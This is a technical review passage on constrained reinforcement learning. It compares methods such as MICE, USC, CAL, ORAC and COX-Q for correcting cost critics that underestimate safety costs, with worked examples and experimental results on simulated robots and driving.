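Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks, with six random seeds, 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. The baselines included PID-Lagrangian and CUP, as well as Saute and Simmer, which aim for zero violations. In navigation, MICE violated the constraint much less than the baselines, with similar or better return. On the velocity tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training and was as safe as Saute and Simmer, with higher return. Its cost estimates were well above those of the baselines, and the bias in its estimates approached zero.

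The MICE experiments are the most direct evidence in this section because they show both a smaller bias in the critic and fewer violations. They do not prove that the smaller bias caused the drop in violations, because MICE also penalises the policy for being near past violations, which could reduce cost even if the critic had no bias to correct.

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues compare MICE with a cost critic based on TD3. They report that MICE corrected the underestimation more accurately and achieved better safety and return. This result would be expected if TD3's two critics share their errors.

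They also replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Return fell, and the agent violated the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. The way these agents use their critics may explain why a larger added cost made the agent less safe. They evaluate an action by its cost advantage, c + γV̂_c(s′) − V̂_c(s), where V̂_c estimates the cost from a state onward. If the program adds a constant u to the cost of every step, V̂_c eventually rises by u/(1 − γ) in every state, which leaves the advantage unchanged. If it adds u to the critic's output instead, the advantage falls by (1 − γ)u, and the agent's prediction of its total cost falls by u. In that case, a constant of 5 loosens the constraint more than a constant of 3.

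The paper describes the constants both as replacing the intrinsic cost and as additions to the cost value function, so either could be correct. The ablation is good evidence that a large constant is a poor substitute for the memory, but weaker evidence that the memory picks the right states, because constants of 3 to 15 are much larger than the environment cost, which is usually 0 or 1 per step. A fairer test would give every state a constant equal to the average intrinsic cost.

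### Does inflation flatten the cost surface?

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) objects that conservative critics inflate costs almost everywhere. According to the paper, this blurs the boundary between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions, so the critic's slope, which the policy follows, becomes weak or misleading. In the worst case, the critic marks nearly every action as unsafe and learning stalls.

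Raising every cost estimate by the same amount preserves the differences between actions until the estimates reach a ceiling. Suppose two actions have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. If the critic adds 0.2 to both, the difference is still 0.5. Adding 0.6 gives 0.7 and 1, which reduces the difference to 0.3, and adding 0.9 gives 1 for both, which leaves no slope between them. CPQ can produce a similar plateau by pushing the estimated costs of unfamiliar actions toward the same level. A safety threshold makes this worse because, once every estimate is above it, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, regardless of reward.

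The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) instead raises the estimated cost of each stored transition by an amount that depends on the critic's uncertainty about it. USC measures this uncertainty by how poorly the rest of the batch determines the network weights that the transition's estimate depends on. The increase is twice as strong where the estimated cost is above the batch average. USC then selects the most uncertain transitions and trains the critic toward a distance-weighted average of costs from similar, less uncertain ones.

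USC compares the stored action with alternatives drawn uniformly from all actions, whereas conservative safety critics draw them from the policy. Bethell and colleagues prove that uniform sampling gives a larger penalty if the policy already avoids costly actions. However, the selection effect arises at the actions the policy prefers, and most uniform samples fall elsewhere.

Two of the formulas printed in USC may be wrong and are worth checking against the code before implementing it. The conservative term has the opposite sign to the one in conservative safety critics, so minimising it would *lower* the estimated cost of the alternatives, contrary to the paper's explanation. The second step appears to average the neighbours' immediate costs, although the critic is supposed to estimate a cumulative cost. For a hopper that just meets its limit, the average immediate cost is 0.025 and the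 cumulative cost is 2.5, so training on immediate costs would make the critic severely underestimate the cumulative cost.

### How the three critics compare

Bethell and colleagues measured the slope error directly on CarGoal2, where a simulated car drives to a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for USC. This supports the objection, since the conservative critic's error was over three times the ordinary critic's. But the evidence comes from a single task, and the conservative critic's result varied a lot (±1.37). That critic was also the best of the three at separating hazardous areas from safe ones.

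The next table gives the average reward and cost per episode during training, over five runs.

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1.0) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5.0) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5.0) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5.0) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
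| FetchReach (5.0) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC had the highest reward of the three on four tasks, but it met the cost limit only on CarGoal1 and FetchReach. The paper's headline claim of about 40% fewer violations seems to refer to CarButton1, where USC's cost was 37% lower than that of an agent with no safety mechanism.

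The conservative critic does not look too cautious in these results. An agent that regarded everything as unsafe should have had low costs and little reward, but the conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary critic on four of the six tasks, and its cost on HalfCheetah was 27 times the limit. A misleading slope could explain the high cost, because it would steer the policy in the wrong direction and might lead it into more danger. When Bethell and colleagues ran the trained agents ten times each, the ordinary critic came closest to low cost and little reward. On CarButton2 it had zero cost but never completed the task, while the conservative critic succeeded in 80% of runs and USC in all of them. USC's average cost there was 13.6, well over the limit of 5.

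### Raising costs only near known hazards

MICE is one answer to the objection because its extra cost depends on the state. The extra cost is highest beside a past violation and falls with distance, which pushes the policy away from the hazard. It is small in well-explored safe areas, and β shrinks as the measured bias disappears. Both USC and MICE avoid inflating costs everywhere, but USC inflates them where the critic is uncertain, while MICE inflates them near states where the agent has already incurred a cost.

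The conservative loss and CPQ can protect against hazards the agent has never met, because they raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions even where no violation has occurred. A memory of past violations, such as the one in MICE, covers only hazards the agent has already met. MICE also fills its memory from the latest policy, so once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the stored examples of it disappear and the memory no longer protects against forgetting it.

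Gao and colleagues suggest two changes for harder settings. When violations are impractical to collect, a programmer could fill the memory from an existing dataset. When the environment's cost signal is noisy, the program could store states whose expected cumulative cost is above a threshold. If the expected cost comes from the critic, this second change risks leaving out the states whose cost the critic underestimates most. Using measured costs from recent episodes would avoid that.

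Bethell and colleagues did not include MICE in their comparison, so it is unclear which rule for placing the extra cost works better. An engineer choosing between them could reset the simulator to saved states, as in the bias measurements, try different actions from each state, and compare the measured differences in cost with those the critic predicts. This test would show whether the critic understates the differences between actions, which can happen even when its average bias is zero.

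## Exploration and training schedules that reduce the error

A pessimistic estimate offsets the cost critic's errors but does not reduce them. A more accurate critic needs less pessimism because its smaller errors leave the policy less to exploit. In the earlier example of ten push-offs, the cost critic underestimated the chosen push-off's cost by 1.09 on average at λ = 1. Halving the cost critic's errors reduces that bias to 0.34. Halving both critics' errors reduces it only to 0.54, because cost errors then influence the choice of action as much as before.

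The critic's errors shrink when it gets more data on the actions the policy takes, or more training on the data it already has. Both can have side effects on safety.

### The augmented Lagrangian in CAL

CAL combines its upper confidence bound with a quadratic penalty, a standard technique in constrained optimisation known as the augmented Lagrangian. Write Q̄ for the average upper bound on cost and w for the weight of the penalty. (Wu and colleagues write this weight as c, which is easy to confuse with the cost.) The policy then maximises

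E[Q̂_r] − λ(Q̄ − d) − (w/2)(Q̄ − d)²

when Q̄ is above d − λ/w, and the reward alone when Q̄ is at or below that level. Differentiating with respect to Q̄ shows that the policy update is an ordinary Lagrangian update with a different multiplier:

effective λ = max(0, λ − w(d − Q̄))

For the hopper, with a limit of 2.5, λ = 1 and w = 10, the effective multiplier is 0 when Q̄ is 2.4, 1 at the limit and 2 when Q̄ is 2.6. At an estimated cost of 2.6, an ordinary multiplier with a learning rate of 0.0003 would take about 33,000 updates to rise from 1 to 2. The proportional term of a PID controller has the same form. FSRL's default adds 0.05 to the multiplier per unit of excess episode cost, or 0.5 per unit on the hopper's critic scale, so the response with w = 10 is 20 times as strong.

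The penalty does not change where training settles, because the effective multiplier equals λ when Q̄ equals d. If the bound is too low by 1, the hopper eventually speeds on 35 steps per episode, as it would without the penalty. The penalty can also react quickly in the wrong direction. In this example, an estimate of 2.4 removes all pressure to reduce cost, even if the true cost is 3.

Wu and colleagues argue that the penalty improves the critics indirectly. An ordinary multiplier lags behind the policy, so a hopper may speed up while λ is low, slow down long after λ has risen, and then speed up again. Each swing leads it to actions whose costs the critics estimate less accurately. With the penalty, the policy stays near one solution, so new data come from the actions it keeps taking. If the critics' errors shrink with the square root of the number of similar transitions, their errors for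 a gait are half as large when the hopper uses only that gait as when it divides its time equally among four. The critics' estimates then differ less, so the upper bound moves down toward their mean.

The supporting proof covers only part of this argument. It defines an "energy" that measures how fast the policy and the multiplier are changing, and shows that this energy falls steadily near a local optimum if w is large enough. The proof assumes that training runs in continuous time and that the estimated reward and cost are smooth functions of the policy. It therefore shows that training can settle at the estimated limit, which may differ from the true limit.

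Without the penalty (w = 0), performance oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and constraint satisfaction. Larger weights reduced the oscillations but slowed the growth in reward. On Hopper and PointButton2, CAL had far fewer training violations than an agent that used the upper bound alone, even when a much larger k made that agent more pessimistic, so stability prevented violations that extra pessimism did not.

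These results concern reward and cost, so they do not show that the penalty made the critics more accurate. The critics' disagreement fell during CAL's training, but disagreement tends to fall in any ensemble as it gets more data. A direct test would compare the critics' measured errors with and without the penalty after the same number of environment steps.

An engineer also has to choose w for each task. Wu and colleagues used 10 on most tasks, 100 on Ant, and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. With w = 1,000 and λ = 1, an estimate only 0.001 below the limit removes the cost term, so the penalty works almost like a switch.

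### More updates per environment step

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. CAL uses a ratio of 20 on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah.

A higher ratio of updates to environment steps lets the critic learn from a violation sooner. The program first draws a new transition after about 3,900 updates on average, which takes nearly four hopper episodes at a ratio of 1 but only about 195 steps at a ratio of 20. However, CAL also updates the policy and the multiplier at every gradient step, so the policy has as many updates in which to exploit the error as it does at a ratio of 1.

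This may be why a high ratio alone did not make other algorithms safe. Wu and colleagues tried ratios of 1, 10 and 20 on Hopper and PointButton2. Raising the ratio improved reward but not constraint satisfaction for the off-policy baselines, which included SAC-Lagrangian with a PID controller. They list the ability to use a high ratio as one of CAL's advantages.

Li and colleagues nevertheless ran CAL with a ratio of 1. In an appendix, they explain that the original experiments had dense costs, such as the robot's speed at every step, whereas their own costs were 0 or 1. They say that with these sparser costs, a high ratio soon made the policy too cautious and limited its reward, but they give no comparison of ratios to support this.

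Sparse costs cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues also used a ratio of 20 on navigation tasks in which most steps have zero cost. PointButton2, CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1 appear in both papers. But the implementations also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.975 instead of 0.99 on these tasks, and they list CAL's randomised ensemble technique as another departure from the original settings.

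The two findings are compatible if extra updates strengthen whatever tendency an algorithm already has, though neither paper tested this explanation. Extra updates give an agent that underestimates cost more chances to exploit its critic before new data arrive, and give an agent with a pessimistic estimate more chances to raise λ. Suppose the pessimistic agent's estimated cost stays 1 above the limit for ten navigation episodes of 400 steps, and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.0005. λ rises by 2 with one update per step and by 40 with 20 updates per step, although the agent has seen no more of its environment. If the agent then avoids everything near a hazard, it collects little data that could lower the estimate.

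An engineer could separate the two effects by raising only the number of critic updates, while keeping the policy and multiplier updates at one per environment step. TD3 (Fujimoto et al.) does this to a small degree, updating its policy once for every two critic updates. Extra critic updates can still overfit the early data, which Markowitz and colleagues address by resetting networks, at some risk to safety. It therefore helps to choose the ratio by measured bias as well as reward. A bias that turns positive while reward stalls suggests that the ratio is too high, but a persistent negative bias needs another remedy.

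### Exploring where cost might be low

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) describe Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC). ORAC shifts the policy's average action toward actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. The lower bound on cost is the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation, computed for each quantile and then averaged over the worst outcomes. ORAC uses the shifted actions only to collect data, and trains the policy itself as in WCSAC.

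During exploration, ORAC weights cost by max(0, λ − (d − lower bound)). This is CAL's effective multiplier with w = 1, but with a lower bound instead of an upper one. A separate limit restricts how far exploratory actions can depart from the policy, and in most of the experiments it shrinks to zero over training.

ORAC was designed to correct *overestimated* costs. In a small maze, the agent can take a long path with a fixed cost of 4 or a short path past a guard post, which costs 2 when the guard is absent and 20 when the guard is present. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes must not exceed 5. If the guard is present in 10% of episodes, the short path costs 3.8 on average but violates this limit. Across ten training runs, WCSAC found the long path in 30% and ORAC in 80%. When the guard was present in 15% of episodes, the figures were 60% and 100%. McCarthy and colleagues attribute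 WCSAC's failures to overestimating the cost of the long path, which kept the agent from trying it.

The same kind of exploration can expose an underestimated cost. Suppose five critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the hopper can choose among ten fast push-offs, each with a true cost of 3.5 against a limit of 2.5. At least one push-off looks safe in about 12% of such states when cost is estimated by the critics' mean. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean raises that to about 99%. When the hopper tries one of these push-offs while exploring, it observes the true cost, and training can correct the critics' estimates before the policy comes to rely on that action.

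Using the lower bound leads to more violations during training, because it favours the same actions as a biased critic, only more strongly. ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration, and McCarthy and colleagues aim only for a policy that is safe at deployment. They suggest switching between optimism and caution depending on whether the agent is meeting its constraint.

Their experiments give limited evidence that the extra data improve the final policy. On PointButton1, the cost limit of 10 applied to the worst half of episodes. The average cost of those episodes was 9.6 for ORAC and 11.9 for WCSAC, but the reported spreads of 3.5 and 2.8 are larger than that gap. ORAC's average reward was slightly lower, 13.9 against 14.2. Both agents had five cost critics and ten seeds, so exploration was the main difference between them.

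In an ablation on the same task, McCarthy and colleagues formed the lower bound by subtracting 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations, and the final average costs were 7.8, 5.4 and 5.9, respectively. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that enough optimism lowers the final cost by leading the policy to gather experience where it is uncertain. This would be consistent with the added experience correcting underestimated costs, but two of the three settings had only four seeds, and they did not measure the critics' bias.

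### How COX-Q limits exploration

Li and colleagues' agent, COX-Q, explores with the same kinds of bounds but tries to keep the cost of exploration within the limit. It moves toward higher reward when the estimated cost is below the limit, and when the estimate is above the limit, it looks for a direction that neither lowers the reward bound nor raises the cost bound.

Suppose the hopper's action has two torques and the policy is equally random in both. The reward bound has slope (3, 0), the cost bound has slope (1, 1), and λ is 1. Subtracting λ times the cost slope from the reward slope gives (2, −1), but moving in that direction still raises cost, because 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. COX-Q removes the part that points along the cost slope, which leaves (1.5, −1.5). A small step in this direction raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. In practice, the calculation weights each direction by the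 policy's randomness.

COX-Q then sets the length of the step using the critics' mean estimate:

1. If the step would lower the estimated cost, the agent takes the full step.
2. If it would raise the cost and the estimate is already above the limit, the agent does not shift its action at all.
3. If it would raise the cost and the estimate is below the limit, the agent shortens the step so that the estimate does not cross the limit.

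For example, if the estimate is 2.3 and a full step would raise it to 2.8, the hopper takes 40% of the step and stops at 2.5.

This protection assumes that the critic is accurate. If the true cost is 3.3 when the estimate is 2.3, the hopper is already over the limit, yet the rule still permits the same step toward higher cost. Li and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that exploration costs are not effectively controlled when the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

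COX-Q therefore also adjusts its maximum step length using recently measured costs. This should help when the critic is wrong, but an engineer should check the rule in the code. As printed, the formula would lengthen steps when recent costs are above the limit, the opposite of what the paper describes. It also compares the average cost of single transitions with d, which limits a discounted sum. For the hopper, a single transition costs at most 1 and d is about 2.5, so the average could never exceed d. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of exploration below the limit, where the text uses the reward slope alone but the pseudocode still subtracts λ times the cost slope.

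### Tests on simulated robots

Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with four off-policy methods: SAC-Lagrangian with conservative double cost critics, CAL, the quantile version of WCSAC, and ORAC. They used ten seeds on four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks. ORAC's code was not available, so they wrote their own version. They could not find stable settings for it on the velocity tasks, so for those tasks they rebuilt it with COX-Q's quantile critics. A poor result for ORAC may therefore be due to the reimplementation.

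On the velocity tasks, COX-Q's test costs quickly fell almost to zero, and its training costs stayed below the limit, with the best control in the middle and late phases. Other methods had higher training costs on at least one task. The paper is inconsistent about whether the cost limit is 25 or 5, which makes these results harder to judge. A training cost of 15 for the hopper, for example, would be well within a limit of 25 but three times a limit of 5.

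On the navigation tasks, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, with the clearest advantage on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit. The on-policy methods also kept to the limit but earned much less reward.

Li and colleagues tested how much exploration contributed by training two variants with the same quantile critics, one without optimistic exploration and one that explored as ORAC does. Both earned more reward than the baselines, so most of the gain in reward came from the critics. On the velocity tasks, ORAC's and COX-Q's exploration both raised training costs, but COX-Q's restrictions kept its costs within the limit.

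Exploration made little difference in navigation. The slopes of reward and cost conflicted in less than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in less than 2% on PointPush1, so COX-Q rarely had a conflict to resolve. Its estimated cost also started above the limit, which kept its exploration steps short. Comparing COX-Q with no exploration therefore partly compares very little exploration with none. The ORAC-style variant lacked these restrictions, so its similar performance is better evidence for Li and colleagues' view that the bottleneck was underestimation from sparse costs more than exploration.

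### Tests in simulated traffic

In the driving experiments, a simulated car had to overtake on a two-lane highway, cross an intersection without traffic lights, or turn at a T-junction. Li and colleagues trained each method for 512,000 steps and tested it in 2,000 episodes per scenario. The table lists collisions in testing, then unsafe events in training (collisions and driving off the road).

| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC-style exploration | COX-Q |
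|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 / 1,570 | 186 / 1,544 | 97 / 3,215 | 99 / 1,665 |
| Intersection | 33 / 1,755 | 23 / 739 | 18 / 3,589 | 12 / 1,123 |
| T-junction | 55 / 1,965 | 36 / 1,675 | 28 / 3,837 | 21 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had fewer test collisions than CAL and SAC-Lagrangian in every scenario, but it had more unsafe events than CAL in training. At the intersection, it had 384 more unsafe events than CAL in training and 10 fewer collisions and off-road events in testing. If both policies kept their test rates after deployment, COX-Q would need about 77,000 trips to avoid as many events as it added in training. That trade may be worthwhile if training takes place in a simulator, but not if it takes place on a road.

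The comparison with ORAC-style exploration is more informative about COX-Q's restrictions, because both agents had the same kind of critics. They had similar numbers of test collisions, 143 and 132, but COX-Q had fewer than half as many unsafe events in training. COX-Q was also less hesitant when overtaking, where it never ran out of time, while the ORAC-style agent did so in 887 of its 2,000 test episodes.

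Each driving agent came from a single training run with one random seed. The 2,000 test episodes measure the resulting policy fairly well but do not show how much another run would differ. Even if we ignore that variation, the gap between 12 and 23 collisions at the intersection is only about 1.9 standard errors.

The cost limit was near zero, and the car's costs stayed above it during training. Under those conditions, the adjustment based on recent costs would have shrunk exploration to nothing, so Li and colleagues turned it off. The experiment tests how COX-Q chooses a direction for exploration, but not whether it can keep exploration within an attainable cost limit.

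### Replaying rare costs

When costs are sparse, the program can also choose stored transitions for training more carefully. Li and colleagues proposed prioritised replay and hindsight replay for this purpose but did not test either. Direct tests on the cost critic of a Lagrangian agent are hard to find.

Prioritised replay samples a transition more often when the critic's estimate is far from its bootstrapped target. A violation the critic did not predict produces a large gap between the two, so the critic would train on it many times. The method is less useful once the error has spread to the targets, because the gap can then be small even where the bias is large.

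Changing how often the program samples each outcome can also bias the estimate. Suppose a push-off has a 1% chance of a cost of 1, but 10% of the transitions sampled for it are costly. The critic learns an immediate cost of 0.1 instead of 0.01. To correct this, the program can multiply the loss by 0.1 for costly outcomes and by 1.1 for the others. The critic then trains on costly examples more often and still learns the right average.

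Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, deliberately keep this kind of bias. Their version of Q-learning replays actions with highly variable rewards more often, and for those actions it replays the worst outcomes seen so far. They prove that the values converge if the replay probabilities do, but to those of an environment where bad outcomes are more common than in the real one. The method learned safe policies in two grid worlds, using a table of reward values and no cost critic. Applied to cost, it would be another form of pessimism and would miss underestimated costs that do not vary.

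A program could also give the critic examples of high-cost transitions before the agent starts to explore. *Recovery RL* (2020) assumes a stored set of transitions that includes violations but need not include successful attempts at the task. It uses this data to constrain exploration, and a separate recovery policy tries to guide the agent back when the estimated risk is too high. This could reduce underestimation early in training if the stored violations resemble those the agent might cause. Keeping high-cost transitions in their own buffer would also stop the program from deleting them once the policy has learned to avoid the hazard.

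Hindsight replay creates new examples by changing the goal of a stored run. To create cost examples, the program can change the limit or the hazard instead. If the hopper's critic takes the speed threshold as an input, a stored step at a speed of 0.6 has a cost of 0 under a threshold of 0.74 and a cost of 1 under a threshold of 0.5. The program can train on both versions without another violation.

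Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, relabel stored runs with different forbidden regions. They make two copies of each run, one with regions that the run avoided and one with regions that it entered, and train a transformer to generate actions for either case. In one test with region settings absent from training, the transformer's normalised cost was 35.7% lower than that of the best competing method, which had been retrained for those settings. The transformer has no cost critic, so this result does not show that relabelling reduces underestimation. Relabelled transitions would be valid for training a critic only if the hazard does not affect the robot's movement. A painted area moved onto the robot's path meets this condition, but a solid obstacle does not, because it would have stopped the robot.

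Some ways of relabelling data would make it worse for training a cost critic. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (2024) relabels goals in a way that reduces the share of violating experience and increases the share of successful runs. This helps the agent learn to reach goals but leaves fewer examples of violations for the network that predicts them.

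Another approach spreads a rare cost over the steps that led to it. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) trains a network to predict a run's total cost and uses the change in the prediction at each step as that step's cost. This gives the critic a signal at every step, and the step costs still add up to the run's original total. With a discounted critic, however, moving a cost earlier makes it count for more. At γ = 0.99, moving half of a cost of 1 from step 100 to the first step raises its contribution to the discounted sum from 0.37 to 0.68, so an engineer would have to recalculate d.

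A hand-designed warning signal can also provide denser costs, but it may teach the agent to avoid the wrong things. Li and colleagues used time to collision and a measure of risk around the car as costs in their driving tasks. Both sped up early learning but produced worse final policies than the simple cost of 10 per unsafe event. The researchers suggest that such measures cover only particular kinds of danger and may restrict what the agent explores.
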